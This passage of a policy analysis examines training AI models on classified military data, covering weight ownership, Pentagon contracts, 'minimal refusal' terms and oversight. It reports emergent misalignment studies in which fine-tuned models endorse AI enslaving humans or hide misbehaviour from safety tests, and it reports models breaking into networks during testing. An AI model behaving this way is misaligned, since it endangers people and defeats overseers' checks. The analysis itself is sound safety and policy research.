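In Buskila's test, Gemma and MedGemma differed in this way on about 30% of the questions. With D = 0.3, finding a five-point gain at the usual 5% significance level takes about 940 cases. Each kind of task needs its own sample, because a gain in reading images could hide a loss in answering questions about reports.

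A fair comparison also needs to let the retrieval system search repeatedly and read whole documents when they fit in the model's context window. Most staff have not had a system like that. In April, according to German, GenAI.mil could not search secure outside databases of top secret files. But 14,000 government teams subscribed to Ask Sage, a platform that can answer questions from restricted documents without training a model on them, so the Department should be able to find people experienced with retrieval.

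The Department could make the test more useful by adding a fifth version, trained on public doctrine, commercial images and invented reports, with access to the same retrieval library. If it did as well as the version trained on secrets, the benefit would have come from skills and style that a model can learn without classified data.

The Department should also decide in advance how large G must be to justify the risk, and should count confident wrong answers separately from admissions that the model doesn't know. The results might well differ between tasks. If training greatly improved the reading of radar images but added nothing to questions about people and places, the Department could train on the images and have the model look up the reports.

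## Who controls a model built for the military

If a test supported training, the Department would have a company's model trained on classified data. Someone would have to own the tuned weights and decide who may retrain them, which requests the model refuses, who may inspect it, and who can stop its use. A contract can give these powers to different parties. No published contract assigns all of them for a model trained on classified data, but existing agreements show which powers each side has tried to keep.

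### Who owns the weights after training

The Department would keep its data, and the company would presumably keep its original model. The tuned weights combine the two. If θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the tuned ones, the training contributed

Δ = θ′ − θ

The Department can't use Δ without θ, because Δ is only a set of corrections to θ. Δ would be as secret as the documents used to produce it, so the company can't have it. Even if Δ were stored as an adapter, the Department would have no right to run it with θ once the company ended the license for θ.

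The military has had trouble getting rights to technical data for its aircraft. In 2006 Congress's auditors reported that the Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport planes at government depots but lacked rights to the data, and some suppliers declined to provide it. Trope's legal analysis, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, uses such cases to explain why the Department of Defense now wants broader rights. The Department's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) replaced 2001 guidance that told officials to acquire only the rights they absolutely needed.

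In August 2025 the Department added a fifteen-page supplement on AI. It listed possible goals of an AI program, including "retraining or tuning models using new or domain-specific data", having other companies modify a system, and avoiding dependence on one supplier. It advises offices that plan to retrain a model to work out in advance how to secure rights to the training data, the weights and the documentation. This advice would apply to training on classified data, though the passages Trope quotes do not mention such training.

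Trope counts nine references to retraining and objects that the Department did not specify who would do it. A developer might retrain its own model for the Department but refuse to give a competitor access to the weights. The Department also wrote that having the weights determines its "ability to modify the model's behavior". Trope fears that the Department could retrain a model bought for reconnaissance to choose targets, despite limits in the contract. The phrase could also refer to something more innocent, such as correcting a model that miscounts ships. But a supplier that hands over its weights has only the contract to prevent retraining for targeting.

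The government does not necessarily have access to a model's weights just because a copy is stored in a government building. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led the Department's Joint AI Center, said it would be "a big deal" if companies had shared their raw weights, because the government could then do much more with the models. Anthropic replied, "we do not share our model weights", according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Claude was by then running on classified networks, on systems that Amazon and Palantir provided. A company could train a model in an accredited data center under a similar arrangement.

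Standard contract rules do little to settle who owns a model built for the military. OpenAI's award was a "prototype other transaction agreement", DefenseScoop reported. Trope notes that such agreements do not have to include the clauses that federal rules require in ordinary defense contracts. Ownership therefore depends on what the two sides negotiated, and the government has blacked out much of the published paperwork.

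Whoever holds the tuned weights also takes on legal duties. US intelligence agencies must follow rules on how long they keep information about Americans and how they search it. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence applied these rules to agencies that fine-tune models on such data. Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that the rules assume information is stored in separate records that officials can label, search and delete, and that weights do not store it this way. Deleting one person's file might therefore require retraining the model.

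### What the contract papers reveal

According to papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and published in September 2026, the Department may give Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI test data, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies agreed to report on their models' performance, forecast how AI will develop and advise on the Department's AI strategy. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the military in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

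One stated purpose of the Department's briefings is to "inform development / release of technologies". A company could learn from a briefing that analysts struggle with radar images of ships, then add public radar images to its next model's training data. The military would get a better model without any secret entering the weights. But the company would also gain valuable knowledge from its government work, which a clause about data ownership might not cover.

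Under the February agreement, OpenAI engineers may work inside military commands, possibly including "combatant commands", the headquarters that direct military operations. They would probably see where the system fails, which would help anyone planning to retrain it. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at the University of Cambridge, described engineers as "working in lockstep" with the Department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers show close cooperation, but redactions make it hard to tell how much of the work concerns targeting.

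### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Version P00003 of OpenAI's contract included a task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". It defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept also received a document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicating that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

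OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Department proposed the wording in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Department's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His denial is narrower because it does not cover contract versions that have since been replaced.

The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Department needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

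Officials sometimes release the wrong file, and both parties to the contract deny that the clause is in force. The signed text could show whether it is, but neither side had provided it when The Intercept published its report. Even by OpenAI's account, the Department had asked for such a model. The text on mission models is redacted in the 27 February version, so that version doesn't show whether any of the request remained.

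None of this shows that anyone trained a model on classified data, since a company can also reduce refusals with invented examples.

The Department has an understandable reason to want fewer refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Emil Michael told Fortune (2026) that he had worried that a guardrail or refusal could leave troops at risk in the next fight. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards".

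The phrase could also mean only that the model should stop refusing legitimate requests. A refusal rate can't distinguish between the two meanings. Suppose a command sends a model 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unlawful. If the model refuses 2% of the lawful requests and 90% of the unlawful ones, its refusal rate is

(198 + 90) / 10,000 = 2.9%

A model that refuses nothing has the lowest possible refusal rate, but it also helps with all 100 unlawful requests. A better contract would set separate targets for lawful and unlawful requests, though the parties would still have to agree on which requests are lawful.

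### What OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI published some of its terms the day after it signed, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The document lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The company says it has "full discretion" over its safety systems, will not supply models without safety training, and will involve staff with security clearances. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones.

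A developer can train refusals into a model's weights, write them into standing instructions that accompany every prompt, or use separate programs called classifiers to screen requests and answers. Training on classified data could weaken the refusals in the weights, but the classifiers would remain in place. A supplier can also change a model's behavior without training. Khlaaf gave the example of xAI's Grok, which praised Hitler in 2025 after the company changed its standing instructions.

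The published contract language is weaker than OpenAI's red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That limit might shrink if the Department changed its policy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent such changes. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published extract supports this best for the directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. It gives no date for the "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence.

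OpenAI argues that the cloud-only rule excludes fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself. The rule makes such weapons harder to build but can't exclude all of them. A drone with a reliable data link could receive instructions from a model on a distant server.

Google accepted different terms in April 2026, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Both drew on reporting by The Information.

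| | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses |
| Weapons and surveillance | Three red lines, with contract terms partly tied to law and policy | "Not intended for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety settings | OpenAI controls them | Google helps change them at the government's request |
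| Power to object | OpenAI can end the contract if the Department breaks it | Google can't veto lawful operational decisions |
| Ownership of tuned weights | Not public | Not public |

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized Google's limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". By these accounts, the Department has more say over what Google's models refuse to do than over what OpenAI's models refuse to do, even though both companies say they oppose the same uses.

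OpenAI's right to end its contract may also be more useful than it would be in an ordinary defense contract. Trope explains that the standard rules can require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, but OpenAI's type of agreement need not include that requirement. OpenAI might be able to shut the service down itself if it runs the servers, but it might have to ask a court to enforce the contract if the Department runs its own copy of the tuned model.

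A company might also hesitate to use its formal rights for fear of how the government would respond. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael said the administration would use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative AI companies.

### What OpenAI's terms leave for training

On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Department agreed on stricter wording about surveillance. The new terms prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the earlier contract language covered only "private information", which could have let the Department use purchased location and browsing records. The two sides had not formally signed the amendment when Axios reported it.

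The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this contract. OpenAI says serving them would require a new agreement, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the requirement as "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds like a smaller step.

As published, these terms restrict who uses the service and for what purpose, not which documents the Department may use for training. OpenAI would need further agreement to supply the NSA with a model trained on the agency's own files. But intelligence agencies send many of their reports to military commands. The report about the frigate might have come from an intelligence agency and now be in the files of a fleet headquarters. It is unclear from the published terms whether the fleet could use it to train an OpenAI model, although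 the agency that wrote it might have to give permission.

The military commands produce plenty of classified material of their own, such as war plans, maintenance records, drone video and assessments of strikes. Excluding intelligence agencies would have little effect on training with this material. It would matter more for the surveillance reports that The Decoder gave as an example of training data, because many of them come from those agencies.

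The line between military and intelligence work is also unclear. Nolan points out that the Defense Intelligence Agency does some work under the laws that govern military operations and some under those that govern intelligence. OpenAI's wording about "intelligence agencies like the NSA" appears to exclude the whole agency, but it does not clearly exclude the intelligence staffs at military commands, who do similar analysis.

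The amendment also leaves unclear whether the Department may train models on data bought from companies. Pirate Wires reports that the Department already fine-tunes AI systems on such data to learn how people generally behave. The Department could argue that the amendment still permits this, because training a model on general patterns is not obviously the same as tracking or monitoring Americans. The resulting model might still make surveillance easier.

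The exclusion may not last, and it may not affect other suppliers. The eight agreements of May 2026 cover "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026), and may contain different terms. xAI, the other company that O'Donnell named, has announced no similar exclusion for intelligence agencies.

### How training on one task can change behavior on others

The Department and a supplier could agree on every rule and still get a model that behaves in ways neither wanted. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterward, the model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time when asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers were that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training examples included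 an explanation that the flawed code was for a computer security class.

Later studies found the effect again but disagreed about how common it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also found that larger models were generally affected more, which matters to the Department because it would probably use large models.

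Most of the models learned their task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented misalignment and kept more than 90% of the improvement on the task. Stopping early may be less helpful for teaching facts, since the methods that worked best for facts used long training on many rewritten versions of each document. An agency might have to choose between a model that knows more and one whose behavior has changed less.

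Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little training on good examples could quickly repair a misaligned model, but most of that rapid repair disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. These results weaken the evidence for both the danger and the easy remedy.

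The experiments used deliberately bad training data, such as flawed code. Accurate intelligence reports are very different, and nobody has published a test of whether training on them causes similar changes. Examples that teach a model to accept requests it used to refuse may be more worrying. For instance, a military model might need to help plan how to deceive an enemy fleet. It could learn that such deception is acceptable for this user and purpose, or become more willing to deceive people in general. The result with the security class suggests that explaining the purpose in the training examples might help prevent the broader change.

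A test for such changes needs more than an overall score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behavior across eight models and 13 sets of training data. Two models can have the same overall rate of misalignment but misbehave in different ways. For an intelligence agency, a model that invents sources is a different problem from one that recommends unnecessary violence.

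The study also compares each tuned model with one trained on similar but harmless data. The effect on behavior k is then

E_k = m_k(θ′) − m_k(θ_c)

where m_k is the rate of that behavior, θ′ is the model tuned on the data in question and θ_c is the comparison model. Suppose a model misleads users in 1% of its answers before training, 3% after training on harmless reports and 4% after training on classified ones. The content of the classified reports accounts for only one point of the increase. The other two come from fine-tuning itself, and the Department would need to fix those as well.

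The choice of test questions also matters, because a model may do well on one question and badly on another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found that the changes from narrow fine-tuning were broad but uneven. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal calculations before the fine-tuning, which might help testers decide where to look.

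Some fixes for misalignment can make it harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three methods reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in certain contexts. A model might then pass a general safety test but behave badly when a prompt resembles its training data. To check for this in a model trained on classified reports, testers would need realistic classified prompts, which outside researchers could not get.

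Outside researchers were able to challenge the early findings on emergent misalignment because they could fine-tune other models and repeat the tests. They could not do this with a classified model. The Department could let them examine a version of the same base model trained on invented reports, which would reveal some side effects of the training method. The Department would still need testers with security clearances to look for effects that depend on the real documents.

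### Who checks the companies' work

The July 2025 agreements require the companies themselves to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The Department reasons that AI developers know best what their next models will be able to do. That is probably true, but the developers also profit when customers consider those models safe enough to buy.

Khlaaf told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She said the companies' risk forecasts had little evidence behind them and tended to emphasize dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to design safeguards, since both had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Those disclosures show that the companies sometimes report serious failures, but an outside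 tester would not have to rely on their willingness to report them.

The Department's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether military systems work in realistic conditions. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the Department had recently cut the office in half. She argued that military systems have long required independent assessment, and that publicly available results suggested the commercial models would not meet the usual standards for critical uses.

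When DefenseScoop asked how the Department had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the 2025 agreements, an official cited "risk management practices" without giving details and said the Department would assess the models' risks during the prototype work. Khlaaf acknowledged that some experimental contracts may not need such assessments. But US forces have since used a language model to help choose targets in a war, where errors are much more serious than in a prototype.

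Shanahan wanted the Department to say plainly that it would test the models. He said confidence in them depends on the companies sharing their own tests and on the government being able to run tests itself. The government would have to do more of the testing for a model trained on classified data, since the tuned copy could not leave approved machines.

The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February agreement. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which may include oversight terms.

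### Whether elected government should set the limits

The Department's main reply to companies that want to restrict its use of AI is that elected government should make such decisions. Michael told reporters in February that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations. He said it was "not democratic" for one company to add its own policy to these, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He was open to some safeguards, but wanted "guardrails tuned for military applications".

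This is a strong argument about who should decide which military actions are acceptable. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. A law can also apply the same limits to every supplier, while OpenAI and Google have negotiated different ones. Khlaaf partly agrees. She told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies had gained power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". But she wants independent experts to assess the systems, and Michael's argument does not cover who would check the Department's own work.

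The argument is weaker when elected representatives have not set the rules. Axios reported at the end of April that Congress was far from passing safeguards for military AI. Until Congress acts, many of the limits, including the directive on autonomous weapons, will come from the officials who want to use the models.

Specific rules would also be difficult to write. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" that gives people time to judge what an AI weapon proposes. Without at least a few seconds, it argues, the human operator may approve everything. Michael gave the example of a drone swarm approaching a base too quickly for people to react. A fixed delay could get people killed in that case, but an exception for emergencies could become broad enough to make the rule meaningless.

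The group also wants Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the Department awards a contract. That check would have to be repeated after a model is trained on classified data, because the original model's test results would no longer apply to the one in use. The armed services committees could receive the new results in classified form, which would give elected representatives some of the oversight that Michael's argument depends on.
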